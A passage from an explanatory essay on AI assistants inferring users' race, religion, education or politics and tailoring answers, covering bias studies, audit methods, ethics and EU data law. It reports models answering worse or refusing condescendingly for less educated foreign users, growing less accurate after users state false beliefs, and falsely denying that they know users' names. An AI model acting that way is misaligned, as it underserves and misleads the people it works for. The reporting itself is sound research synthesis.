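In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be. In the study's version of the request, the name shifted the balance between the two meanings when the user asked for "5" projects, but not for "some". Testers should therefore try several wordings before drawing conclusions about a task.

In a random sample of messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the bias, since the finished models showed roughly a fifth as much as they had before that stage.

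With GPT-4o mini, names stored in memory led to harmful stereotypes about twice as often as names in custom instructions. This may be because ChatGPT added a note to the custom instructions telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests. A builder could test whether a similar note reduces the effect of stored memories.

The results on gender are more reliable than those on race, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. A name is also weak evidence about a person's life, so these low rates do not show what a model does with richer information.

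### Descriptions of education and political views

Two studies gave models more information about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,000 science questions and 817 questions that test for common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. Each question has a right answer, so the test can detect worse service, not just different service. One comparison used pairs of biographies that listed the same hobbies in similar wording but differed in education. The table gives the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

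| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when the Iranian user had little education, and hardly fell when the user was highly educated. Llama's accuracy fell for every biography, most for the less educated Iranian but almost as much for the highly educated American, so any extra text may have lowered it. Comparing two biographies is fairer than comparing each with no biography, which mixes the effect of extra text with the effect of the person described.

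Some of Claude's failures were refusals. It declined about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. Asked which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, it answered "nuclear" when no biography was given, but offered a less educated Russian user a chat about fishing or folk music. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of them.

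Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were often caricatures. One describes a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fixing old cars. The biographies also state a user's education and origin outright, so the study shows how a model may use such facts, not how often it infers them.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) come closer to testing inference in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, because they gave ChatGPT political opinions without naming a party. The four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, were typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter. They supplied these through memory or custom instructions, used an account with neither as a neutral comparison, and then asked eight questions on other subjects.

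When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested completing border barriers under the conservative instructions, and clean energy and automatic voter registration under the liberal ones. None of the four opinions mentioned borders or energy, so the model seems to have inferred a wider political outlook from them.

The numbers are much less clear. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words in both divided by the number in either. Answers for the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.24 for opposed political versions. Because the study had only one answer to most questions in each condition, and answers that should have been alike varied so much, it can suggest an effect but not measure its size.

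ChatGPT stored the liberal account's support for diversity programmes after one message, but had not stored the conservative account's opposition to them after 20 messages, and did so only when told to remember it. This was an incidental observation from one account on each side, and the earlier conversations differed, so it could be chance. It is also worth testing on a larger scale, because a memory system that records some views more readily than others could serve users unequally before the model writes any answer.

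### What happened in people's own accounts

Real users rarely state their race or begin with a biography. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Beyond PII*), studied the answers people got from their own chatbots. The study recruited 800 Americans in April and May 2025, 400 of whom used ChatGPT and 400 Gemini. Each group had 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. Participants turned personalisation on, pasted 13 fixed questions into new chats, and sent back the answers.

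Nine of the questions asked for recommendations: haircuts, films, cuisines, dating apps, companies, restaurants, university subjects, credit cards and neighbourhoods in California. Two were science questions and two asked whether an action was ethically acceptable. The researchers analysed the restaurant question separately, to see whether the chatbots used location. For the other 12 questions they preregistered 22 hypotheses, mostly about differences by gender or race.

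To compare men with women, say, they worked out what share of each group's suggestions every item made up. If item i has share pᵢ among men and qᵢ among women, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance D between the groups is given by

D² = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The distance is zero when both groups receive the same mix and grows as the mixes diverge. A program then shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how large the distance would be by chance alone.

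After correction for the number of tests, most differences were not significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods by gender, which is more worrying because American law restricts discrimination in credit and housing. The cards it suggested to men had slightly higher annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly higher incomes. Wang and colleagues call for further analysis.

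The team then repeated the recommendation questions with simulated users, indicating each user's identity with a name or a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black", and found much larger differences. With the explicit sentence, ChatGPT's underlying model recommended *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of the white ones. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of the 400 real users, half of whom were Black. The model recommended *Little Women* to all the simulated women and none of the simulated men, which also did not happen among real users.

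The simulated figures are very poor estimates of what happens in practice. Part of the gap arises because a user who writes "keep in mind that I am Black" is asking the chatbot to take race into account, and most real users had made no such request. The simulation measures how the model uses a declared identity, while the field study's results depend on both whether the system had picked up an identity and whether it used it. If a chatbot had not picked up a participant's race, equal recommendations can't show how it would treat race after detecting it.

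The field study could also have missed moderate effects. With 200 people in each group and a suggestion that goes to about half of them, the groups' rates would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The nonsignificant result therefore rules out differences like those in the simulation, but not small ones.

When the chatbots seemed to tailor their answers, they often did it poorly. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. It recommended apps aimed at queer people to only 14 of its 77 queer users. The answers don't show whether it had made a wrong inference about these users or none at all.

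Wang and colleagues also tested whether the systems had access to users' locations and names. After excluding answers that named only chain restaurants, they found that 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant suggestions and 81% of Gemini's were local to the user, so both had some access to location. When users had put their name in the custom instructions, ChatGPT said 39% of the time that it did not know their name. When they had not, it gave a name 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. The false denials match those that Kantharuban and colleagues found about race, and with names anyone can check the answer.

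Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 238 had stored memories, and more than half of those had not known the feature existed. The entries people agreed to share included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and facts about friends and their children. One participant said all of their stored memories were false. Among people with stored memories, 21% shared them without payment and 44% did so for an extra 40 cents. After looking through the memory settings, 91% of participants said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing their answers, only 26% chose to leave personalisation on.

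### Newer models

The field study used small, fast models from 2024 and early 2025. In 2026, the forum author whose emoji and spelling tests are described in the previous section tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. These models still produced stereotypes when they wrote stories. Given only a character's name, they wrote that José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

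The most informative test compared what a model inferred about users' incomes with the salary advice it gave them. Over several messages, one user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Neither stated an income. Both then asked the same question about salary, and only afterwards was the model asked what it thought they earned. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, roughly a tenfold difference. Its salary advice had differed by only about 2%, at about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed the same general pattern, while GPT declined to estimate an income but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

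The author had earlier steered the activations of three small open models towards higher socioeconomic status, which is nearly the direct intervention that Jin and colleagues wanted. Recommended salaries rose by 141%. The comparison suggests that later training has weakened the link between what a model infers and what it advises. But steering changes the inference much more strongly than a few messages do, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

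The newer models did follow the cues on matters of taste. They recommended more romance when a book request had a cheerful greeting and an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked, the model said the cheerful user was probably a woman. Travel suggestions stressed safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife for users who seemed masculine. Some of this may be a response to the tone of the message rather than a guess about gender, because a playful request could lead to lighter books for anybody.

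The author hypothesises that training has taught models to ignore inferred identity where using it would look like discrimination, and to use it where it would look like personalisation. Eloundou and colleagues found that stereotypes were most common in stories, which fits this hypothesis. The field study fits it less well, because film recommendations hardly differed between groups, while Gemini's credit card recommendations did. Builders should test each kind of request they care about, including those where they expect no effect.

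One person ran these tests informally, with few repetitions and hand-picked cues. All 40 answers about chest symptoms took the user seriously regardless of the name, but 40 answers could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred. The salary result also has an innocent explanation, because what a job should pay depends more on the job than on the applicant's current salary.

### Auditing without knowing who the users are

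To check whether an assistant serves women or Muslims worse than others, an auditor needs to know which users are women or Muslims. This is harder when the assistant avoids collecting such facts. Having a model infer them from the chats repeats the practice in question and gives unreliable groups. For instance, an audit of Zaman and Garimella's ChatGPT histories that relied on Llama's guesses would have included no older users.

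Volunteers can state their own attributes and use their own accounts, as in Wang and colleagues' study. This is the only one of these methods that captures a person's real history, writing style and choice of topics, but it is slow and expensive. In pilot tests, participants tired after 13 questions, and many dropped out when the researchers required them to upload their memories. Volunteer groups can also differ in more than the attribute under test. Among the ChatGPT users, 26 of the 100 Black men were under 25, compared with only 2 of the 100 white men, so age could partly explain a difference between the two groups. An auditor should match the groups on such traits or adjust for them.

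Swapping names requires no knowledge of the real users, and a company can repeat it on large numbers of real messages. To protect the people who wrote them, Eloundou and colleagues removed personal details, had a model instead of staff read the private chats, showed human raters only chats that were already public, and published only general results. As a result, outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. The method also changes only the name, so it will not detect the problem if women get worse answers because they tend to ask about other subjects than men or phrase their questions differently.

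With synthetic users, the tester knows every attribute because she invented it, so she can study religion, disability or income without asking anybody. But she risks creating caricatures. Wang and colleagues point to a compromise from audits of recommender systems, in which researchers create "sock puppet" accounts and give them realistic histories before testing them. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did this on a very small scale, with three accounts. To test the care-home question, a tester could build accounts like Samira's and Helen's from weeks of ordinary requests about recipes, shift patterns and bus times, then change a few of the cues and use both accounts to ask for the same advice.

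The methods work best together. Auditors can run enough synthetic users to search many topics for possible effects, use name swaps to track the known ones each time the model changes, and recruit volunteers to find out whether an effect reaches real people and how large it is. They should keep whatever the volunteers disclose about themselves in a research file that the assistant cannot read. Otherwise, the audit would give the assistant the sensitive information it is supposed to do without.

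## Judging whether tailoring to an inferred identity is a harm

The fourth premise of the dilemma is that an assistant wrongs users when it infers their sensitive attributes and tailors answers to those attributes. Such tailoring might always wrong users, so that the assistant would wrong Samira even if its guess were accurate and its answer useful. Or it might wrong them only when it goes badly, in which case builders need to know what makes it go badly.

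Suppose the assistant guesses from the Friday prayers that Samira is Muslim and that she puts family duty first. Because of that guess, it opens its answer with ways for relatives to share her father's care, and she never learns why.

### The guess may be false

Models often guess a user's identity wrongly, and an answer tailored to the wrong identity can be worse than an untailored one. If Samira does not want to nurse her father and hoped to hear that she does not have to, advice on sharing his care among relatives adds to the pressure on her.

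A defender of tailoring can reply that this objection applies only to inaccurate guesses, and that not tailoring also involves a guess. An assistant that seems to write for nobody in particular may still assume a typical user. Kantharuban and colleagues found, for instance, that default recommendations already resembled those for white users. The fair comparison is therefore between the errors of inferring a user's identity and the errors of assuming a typical user. But more accurate inference would not fully answer the objection, because the errors fall mostly on people who differ from their group. A daughter who disagrees with most of her community gets the wrong answer every time the system relies on the group's views, even if it identifies her group correctly.

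### A true guess may still slight the individual

Now suppose that Samira is Muslim and does put family duty first. She might still complain that the assistant stereotyped her. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) discusses this kind of complaint, starting with a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. The managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter popular with rowdy gay and transgender teenagers, told staff to stop serving the troublemakers, and staff took this to mean anyone who looked queer. A gay rights group handed out leaflets asking the restaurant to consider how each person behaved. Even if most of the young queer customers had been rowdy, a quiet one would have had a fair complaint, so a complaint about a generalisation can be fair even when the generalisation is accurate.

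Beeghly shows that judging people by their group is often acceptable, so a blanket rule against it can't explain why tailoring to an inferred identity would be wrong. For example, a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket does nothing wrong when she looks for someone in uniform, assumes that the person works there, and expects help.

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, offers a narrower principle, which does not require anyone to give up generalising. What deserves respect, on his account, is a person's autonomy, her capacity to shape her own life. In Beeghly's summary, someone who judges another person must meet two conditions:

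- **Character:** he gives reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- **Agency:** if he makes a judgement about her choices, he does not belittle her capacity to make them.

One can believe that many Muslim daughters care for their parents at home and still recognize that Samira is free to do otherwise, but assuming that she could never accept a care home because she is Muslim denies her that freedom.

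Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that using group information can be compatible with respecting someone's individuality. A racial inference fails to respect her individuality when it crowds out evidence of her own choices. He compares this to judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the materials. Respect can also require attention to race. For example, if bias has distorted the records a college uses to choose students, an admissions officer who ignores race will misread what some applicants have achieved.

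By this standard, an assistant clearly fails Samira if she writes that she would rather not be her father's carer and it still opens with family duty. Her actual message is harder to judge because it contains almost no evidence of her values. Even the prayers were her father's choice. But evidence can be reasonably available without being in the message, since the assistant can ask in one sentence what matters to her. If it guesses from her religion instead, it substitutes her group for evidence it could easily have had.

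Beeghly thinks Eidelson's two conditions miss some of what is wrong with stereotyping. She imagines a man from a closed sect who rides past the Dewey's protest on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He has no practical way to learn about them, and he may well believe they chose their lives freely. He could meet both conditions and still wrong them. She concludes that the complaint about individuality explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and that it always depends on a deeper objection, such as disrespect.

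A builder should also consider the content of the stereotype. Assuming that a Muslim user cares about family and assuming that a user with little schooling cannot follow a scientific answer both rely on the user's group, but the second assumption also demeans the person. Respect is an attitude, and it is unclear whether a language model has attitudes, so a complaint of disrespect is easier to direct at the company, which decided that a guess based on group was good enough.

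### Whether an unused guess can wrong someone

An assistant might guess Samira's religion and then give her the same answer as everyone else. Most people would see no harm in that, but some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person before anyone acts on it.

Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, considers someone who infers from a customer's race that the customer tips badly. On most accounts, racist beliefs are wrong because they distort the facts or rest on mistaken reasoning. Basu argues that the believer can wrong the customer even if the belief is true and the evidence supports it. An unjust society can produce evidence that fits racist conclusions. Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, similarly argues that people can discriminate in thought without expressing their views.

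If a belief alone could wrong someone, and this applied to machines, keeping religion out of the answer would not be enough, because the model's activations could already wrong Samira. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* presents the opposing view ("doxastic" means relating to belief). One of its examples is the belief that somebody works for the caterer. The paper separates the question of whether this belief alone wrongs anyone from everything connected with the belief. Much of the hurt in such a case might come from what accompanies the belief, such as a careless glance or a request for another drink.

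For an assistant, the opposing view is more practical. Testers can measure whether a guess changes the answers, and builders can prevent the system from recording it. A model can't process a message about Friday prayers without registering what they suggest about the user's religion, so forbidding the guess would come close to forbidding the model to read the message. Basu's argument still gives builders a reason not to seek out such conclusions. Compiling a list of users' likely religions is more objectionable than picking up a hint while answering a question.

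### Consent and correction

The argument from consent rests on the claim that people should have some say over what others conclude about them and how those conclusions are used. A user has no say if an assistant tailors its answers to a guess about her without asking her or showing her the guess. A human adviser's assumption usually shows in a question or remark, so the person being advised can correct it by saying "I'm not religious". When the guess is hidden, the user sees only an answer with a slightly odd emphasis and has no stated assumption to dispute.

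However, people rarely ask permission to adapt to each other. A pharmacist who speaks more slowly to an elderly customer has not wronged him, and conversation would be impossible if every adjustment needed consent. This is a good argument against requiring consent when the adjustment is small and easy to notice, but it is weaker when a system keeps its conclusions about a user for months and applies them to requests on other subjects.

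The argument is mainly an objection to secrecy. A builder who discloses the guess and lets the user change it has answered most of that objection. Agreement through a settings menu is not enough, though, because many participants in the field study by Wang and colleagues had not known that ChatGPT's memory existed. The researchers conclude that opt-in switches and notices alone cannot protect users, and that outside researchers and regulators also need to see how companies personalise answers. Users also cannot consent for everyone they mention. Samira's message includes her father's religion and illness, and he may no longer be able to consent.

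### Information that leaves its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is private when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was given. Whether a flow fits depends on who receives the information, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Wang and colleagues give the example of race, which may be welcome in a request for culturally relevant books but objectionable in a loan decision.

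The theory supports an objection to some tailoring. Samira mentioned the prayers to explain how her father got lost. The assistant keeps to that purpose if it uses them to judge how dangerous it is for him to walk alone. If it uses them a month later to choose her news or insurance, it treats a remark about her father as a statement about herself. Using them to guess her views on family care falls between these cases, because the assistant is still trying to help with her question, but she did not mention the prayers for that purpose.

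People notice such shifts. In a study of ChatGPT histories, Monteiro and colleagues describe a user who had asked for ideas for a course called "acting for business" and then learned that a model had inferred an interest in acting. Other inferences came from a second person on a shared account or from text the user had only pasted in.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply here because few settled norms exist for a machine that the same person uses for spreadsheets in the morning and to talk about grief at night. People also sometimes disclose things so that the listener will infer more, as when a patient describes symptoms hoping the doctor will work out something the patient doesn't know. Norms can change for the worse, too. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people rated their current location as more sensitive than their sexual orientation or credit score. If years of tracking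 have since made people indifferent, that would not show that the tracking was acceptable. Contextual integrity is therefore most useful for identifying a change of purpose or recipient that needs a justification, and less useful for judging a single conversation in which the assistant is plainly trying to answer the question.

### Values as a means of persuasion

A speaker who knows what a listener cares about can choose the words most likely to persuade her. If the assistant, or an advertiser behind it, knows that Samira feels guilty about leaving her father, it can sell her a monitoring system or an expensive home as proof of love. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or worries about status. In Wang and colleagues' study, one person's ChatGPT memory recorded a plan to try Claude, a competing assistant.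 A company could use such a record to keep a customer from leaving. These studies support a concern that companies have the motive and opportunity to use such knowledge, but neither measured whether it changes anyone's mind.

The same knowledge also improves honest explanation. A nurse who knows that a daughter values her father's independence can explain that a locked door would frighten him and that a door alarm would leave him freer. She is in a sense persuading the daughter, but with reasons the daughter accepts and could examine. Whether tailoring is a harm depends on whose interests the speaker serves and whether the tailored reasons are true and complete.

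This argument applies to declared values as well as inferred ones. If Samira states her values, an advertiser can exploit them just as easily, and probably more accurately. Inference adds the danger that she does not know what the advertiser knows, and so has no reason to be on her guard. Limits on advertisers and on commercial motives therefore matter however a system learns what its users value.

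### What users say they want

One argument for tailoring is that people adapt to each other all the time. Another is that if an assistant refuses to tailor its answers, minorities get answers written for the majority. When Samira gets such an answer, the assistant has not treated her neutrally. Many users also want adaptation, though more for some tasks than for others.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans in spring 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each participant decided whether a chatbot should personalise its answer to each of 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 60. The researchers defined personalisation as automatic adaptation that the user had not requested, based on information the chatbot already had or had inferred.

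| Question or kind of question | Share wanting personalisation |
|---|---|
| What to make for dinner | 66% |
| How to discuss strengths and weaknesses in an interview | 63% |
| Travel questions on average | 57% |
| Health questions on average | 41% |
| Legal questions on average | 31% |
| Writing or correcting a short Python program | 21% |

People can want a personal answer without wanting one based on their identity. A chatbot might, for example, use someone's allergies or cooking skills to suggest dinner. When Wang and colleagues asked about using race, support among Black respondents was highest for a poem about identity and belonging, but even then only 36% wanted the chatbot to use race. Among white respondents, support was highest for a haircut, at 27%. Using gender was more acceptable for some tasks, and 56% of women wanted it used for advice on what to wear to a summer wedding.

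The participants also wrote instructions telling a chatbot when to personalise, but these conflicted. About 22% wanted no personalisation of work topics, while 9% wanted it only for work. Many instructions were too vague to follow. Wang and colleagues warn that companies may use these problems to justify collecting far more data, since a builder could decide to use people's behaviour to infer what they want.

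### The personalisation double bind

Black respondents worried more than white respondents that a chatbot would stereotype them, and also that its answers would be too generic. Women worried more than men about both. Wang and colleagues describe these groups as being in a double bind, because turning personalisation on exposes them to stereotypes and turning it off gets them answers made for somebody else. Those answers confirm that the designers did not have people like them in mind.

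The concept comes from Hirji's *Oppressive Double Binds* (2021). Her first example is a junior philosophy professor who is the only woman and the only person of colour in her department. Students from underrepresented groups come to her for support. If she gives it, she loses research time and reinforces a system that leaves this work to people like her. If she refuses, she helps to keep the profession as it is. Hirji argues that this is a double bind because the professor's own success and the struggle against the unfairness depend on each other, so either option does some damage to both and helps to sustain what holds her back. A white politician who would lose votes by defending asylum seekers also faces a painful choice, between his career and his principles, but he is not in a double bind because he is not a victim of the system he would be opposing.

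The survey shows two unwelcome options, but Hirji's definition also requires that each choice help keep the disadvantage in place. That is plausible if companies learn from what users do. People who turn personalisation off give a company little reason to serve them better, and if people put up with stereotyped answers, the company may conclude that the stereotype works. Wang and colleagues offer the idea as a conceptual tool and say it needs more investigation.

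A company that looked only at its settings data would miss the problem and conclude that Black and white users felt the same. All four groups were about equally willing to turn personalisation on, and more than half of each group would have enabled every type on offer.

In Hirji's account, a compromise doesn't solve the professor's problem, because doing a little mentoring has some of the drawbacks of each choice. A chatbot's designers have more freedom because they decide what the options are. Wang and colleagues suggest tailoring the default answer less closely to Western, educated users. Everyone would then share the discomfort of imperfect answers, and people in minorities would have less reason to accept profiling to get useful answers.

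### How people react to inferences about themselves

The survey asked about hypothetical answers, whereas Monteiro and colleagues (2026) showed people what a model could conclude from their own conversations. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their histories to a tool that extracted facts, drew inferences from them, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. In each of six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive. One person had only one inference about relationships, so the study collected 215 ratings instead of 216.

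The participants were more curious than upset. Their mean comfort was about 4 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. People minded intrusive inferences more when they could not see how the system had made them. Mean comfort was 3.17 for intrusive inferences they expected, and lowest, at 1.74, for intrusive inferences that surprised them.

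Discomfort had two main sources, which match the first two arguments in this section. In 22 cases the participant found the inference both wrong and uncomfortable, as when the system treated a single request as a lasting habit. In another 15 cases the inference was accurate, but the participant did not want it to surface. One person felt violated by a correct inference that linked legal records to gender identity. Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate.

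People's comfort with an inference varied widely with who used it and for what purpose. Mean comfort was 3.75 if the platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose adverts, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the user. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from these figures whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. The results fit the objection from contextual integrity, because people found the same inference less acceptable when it was used outside the conversation.

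A sample of 18 people can show that certain reactions occur and what reasons people give for them, but not how common they are. Even if the participants had been drawn at random, a result of 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to over nine tenths. They were not drawn at random. They were mostly enthusiastic users, and they had agreed to upload their chat histories to a research tool, which the most private people would refuse to do. The difference in comfort between recipients is more reliable than the average comfort, because the same people rated the same inferences for each recipient. Participants also judged statements on a screen, not answers that a chatbot had quietly changed because of those statements. Someone may enjoy reading a description of herself and still object to receiving different advice because of it.

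Even a perfect survey would not settle the moral question. People can accept a practice because they know little about it. In the field study, most participants turned against personalisation once they had seen the answers. Acceptance also depends on morally irrelevant details. Survey participants wanted personalisation on 43.5% of questions when the chatbot had the face of a white woman and on 40.6% when it had the face of a Black woman. And a person the system gets wrong still has a complaint, even if most users are comfortable with the practice. Users' acceptance is still evidence, particularly about which changes of purpose violate their expectations, and it is stronger evidence when they have seen the inference and the resulting answer.

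### Why the verdict differs by case

No single argument or reply settles whether every kind of tailoring is acceptable. Jin and colleagues therefore propose judging implicit personalisation one application at a time, using questions from three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, so they ask whether the tailored answer does more good than the plain one, for whom, and over what period. Deontology concerns duties, so they ask whether using the attribute breaks a law or regulation. Contractualism looks for principles that people could agree on, so they ask whether the community accepts the practice after discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented.

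They apply the framework to three cases. They judge it good when a user's spelling suggests she is American and the model answers that a football is brown, since that is probably the kind she meant. They judge it bad when the model writes a weaker essay for a student because the student writes in African American English or as a second-language speaker. They call the result mixed when a user says that the earth is flat and then asks whether vaccines cause autism, because a model that adapts to her may please her while misinforming her.

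In tests, all but one of eight early models became less accurate after the user had stated a false belief. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly 89% when the user had stated a true belief and about seven percentage points lower when the user had stated a false one. It seems too generous to call the effect on users mixed. A user who asks a factual question and gets a worse answer is satisfied only as long as she doesn't know what happened.

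Jin and colleagues phrase the question about duties too narrowly. An assistant can obey every law and still let a user's religion stand in for her own choices, the failure Eidelson describes. A builder should ask Eidelson's question as well as the legal one. A strength of the framework is that it counts omissions. Jin and colleagues call a model misaligned when it fails to tailor but should, just as they do when it tailors wrongly, so ignoring Samira's circumstances also needs a justification.

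### Tests for a designer

A designer can apply these arguments before release by using three tests. The tests work only if the answer is accurate whoever asks, because the flat-earth believer might well endorse an answer that misled her.

The first test is whether the user would endorse the adaptation if someone told her about it. A designer can check this by writing out the explanation. "I covered the nights first because you work nights" would satisfy almost anyone. "I put care at home first because your father's prayers suggested that you are Muslim" would offend many people, including some who liked the advice. The designer should show such explanations to people from the group concerned, especially those who differ from most of it.

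She should then check whether the user could correct the guess. Samira needs to be able to see it, change it in a few words, and get a new answer based on the change. If the system has stored the guess, her correction must also update the stored copy, or the system will repeat the mistake the next time she asks about her father.

The last test is whether the answer would be worse for the user if the guess were wrong. The designer imagines sending the answer written for a dutiful Muslim daughter to one who wants her father to move out. She only has to read a few extra lines if the assistant has changed the order of the options, but if it has left out care homes, she may never learn about the one that would have suited him.

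The other tests can be less demanding when a wrong guess would do little harm. If a user asks what colour a football is, the assistant doesn't need to offer a way to correct its guess about which kind she means, particularly when the answer can mention both. If a wrong guess would deprive her of something important, such as medical information or a cheaper loan, the assistant should not act on the guess without telling her, however accurate such guesses are on average. It can ask her, or give the answer it would give anyone.

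## Where the law restricts inference and where safety calls for it

European and American law already restrict some tailoring to inferred identity, depending mostly on the kind of data and business involved. But inferring more about a user is sometimes safer. If an assistant does not detect that a user is 13 or is considering suicide, it may give her an answer that would be harmless to most people but dangerous to her.

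### When a guess counts as protected data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, including a company's inferences about that person. Article 9 sets stricter rules for special categories of data, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, as O'Donoghue, Lawrence and Wilde-Detmering explain in *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data*. For an assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. Age, sex and income are not on the list, so a company can infer them on one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

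The EU's Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that Article 9 also covers data that reveal one of these attributes only indirectly. A Lithuanian executive had objected to filing a declaration of interests that the authorities would publish online. According to the law firm Wyrick Robbins, the form asked for the name of a spouse or partner, which could show that he lived with someone of the same sex. The Court held that publishing such a name is processing under Article 9. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq says the special categories include data that become sensitive only through "deduction or cross-referencing".

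On this reading, Samira's mention of Friday prayers could be protected even before a model guesses her religion, because a reader could deduce her religion from it. Her message also contains health data about her father, who may be unable to consent, so a careful builder has an Article 9 problem even if the assistant infers nothing.

In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said that the Article 9 prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. Lawyers still disagree about how likely an inference must be before ordinary data become sensitive. If any possible deduction counted, almost every long conversation would fall under Article 9. Britain's data protection regulator also considers purpose, and treats data as sensitive when a company uses them to infer a protected attribute or to treat people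 differently because of it.

The law is less settled on guesses that a system never stores. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, and storage is only one example, so a guess that shapes an answer and is then discarded probably counts. It is much less clear whether a model processes religious data merely because its activations encode a user's likely religion while it answers a question about care homes. The existing rulings concern published names, browsing records and pharmacy orders, and do not address this.

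The Court has also limited what companies may do with sensitive data they already have. According to the law firm Chrysostomides, it ruled in October 2024 that a social network may not use all the data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type. A chatbot company that sold advertising would face the same limit if it reused what users had said about their health or beliefs.

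Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data rules give people too little control over what companies infer about them. They proposed a right covering inferences that could damage someone's privacy or reputation, as well as hard-to-verify inferences that companies use for important decisions. The company would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. It would be hard to show, for example, that a father's prayers are an acceptable basis for inferring that his daughter puts family duty first, or that the method is statistically reliable. The right remains a proposal, but builders could use its requirements to review their own systems.

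### Changes under negotiation, and the ban on biometric inference

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission published in November 2025, could loosen these rules. The formal proposal keeps the definition of sensitive data, although the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft would have narrowed the Court's broad view of inferred data. The proposal adds an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. A company relying on it would have to remove such data when it found them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. This would help a company whose training data contain stray medical details more than one that wants to tailor answers to users' religion.

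Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half of the package on May 7, 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and that half has been in force since July. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) reports that the half amending the GDPR had not reached political agreement by the middle of the year. In comments the Council of the EU collected in March, Latvia objected to a special exception for one technology. Unless a final text changes Article 9, the Court's broad reading still applies.

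Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has separately prohibited systems that sort individuals by using biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. The ban applies only to biometric data, which come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover a model that infers Samira's religion from what she writes about Friday prayers. A voice assistant that sorted speakers by religion from the sound of their speech could fall within the ban. Another provision, which does apply to text, forbids systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause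 significant harm.

### Housing and credit in the United States

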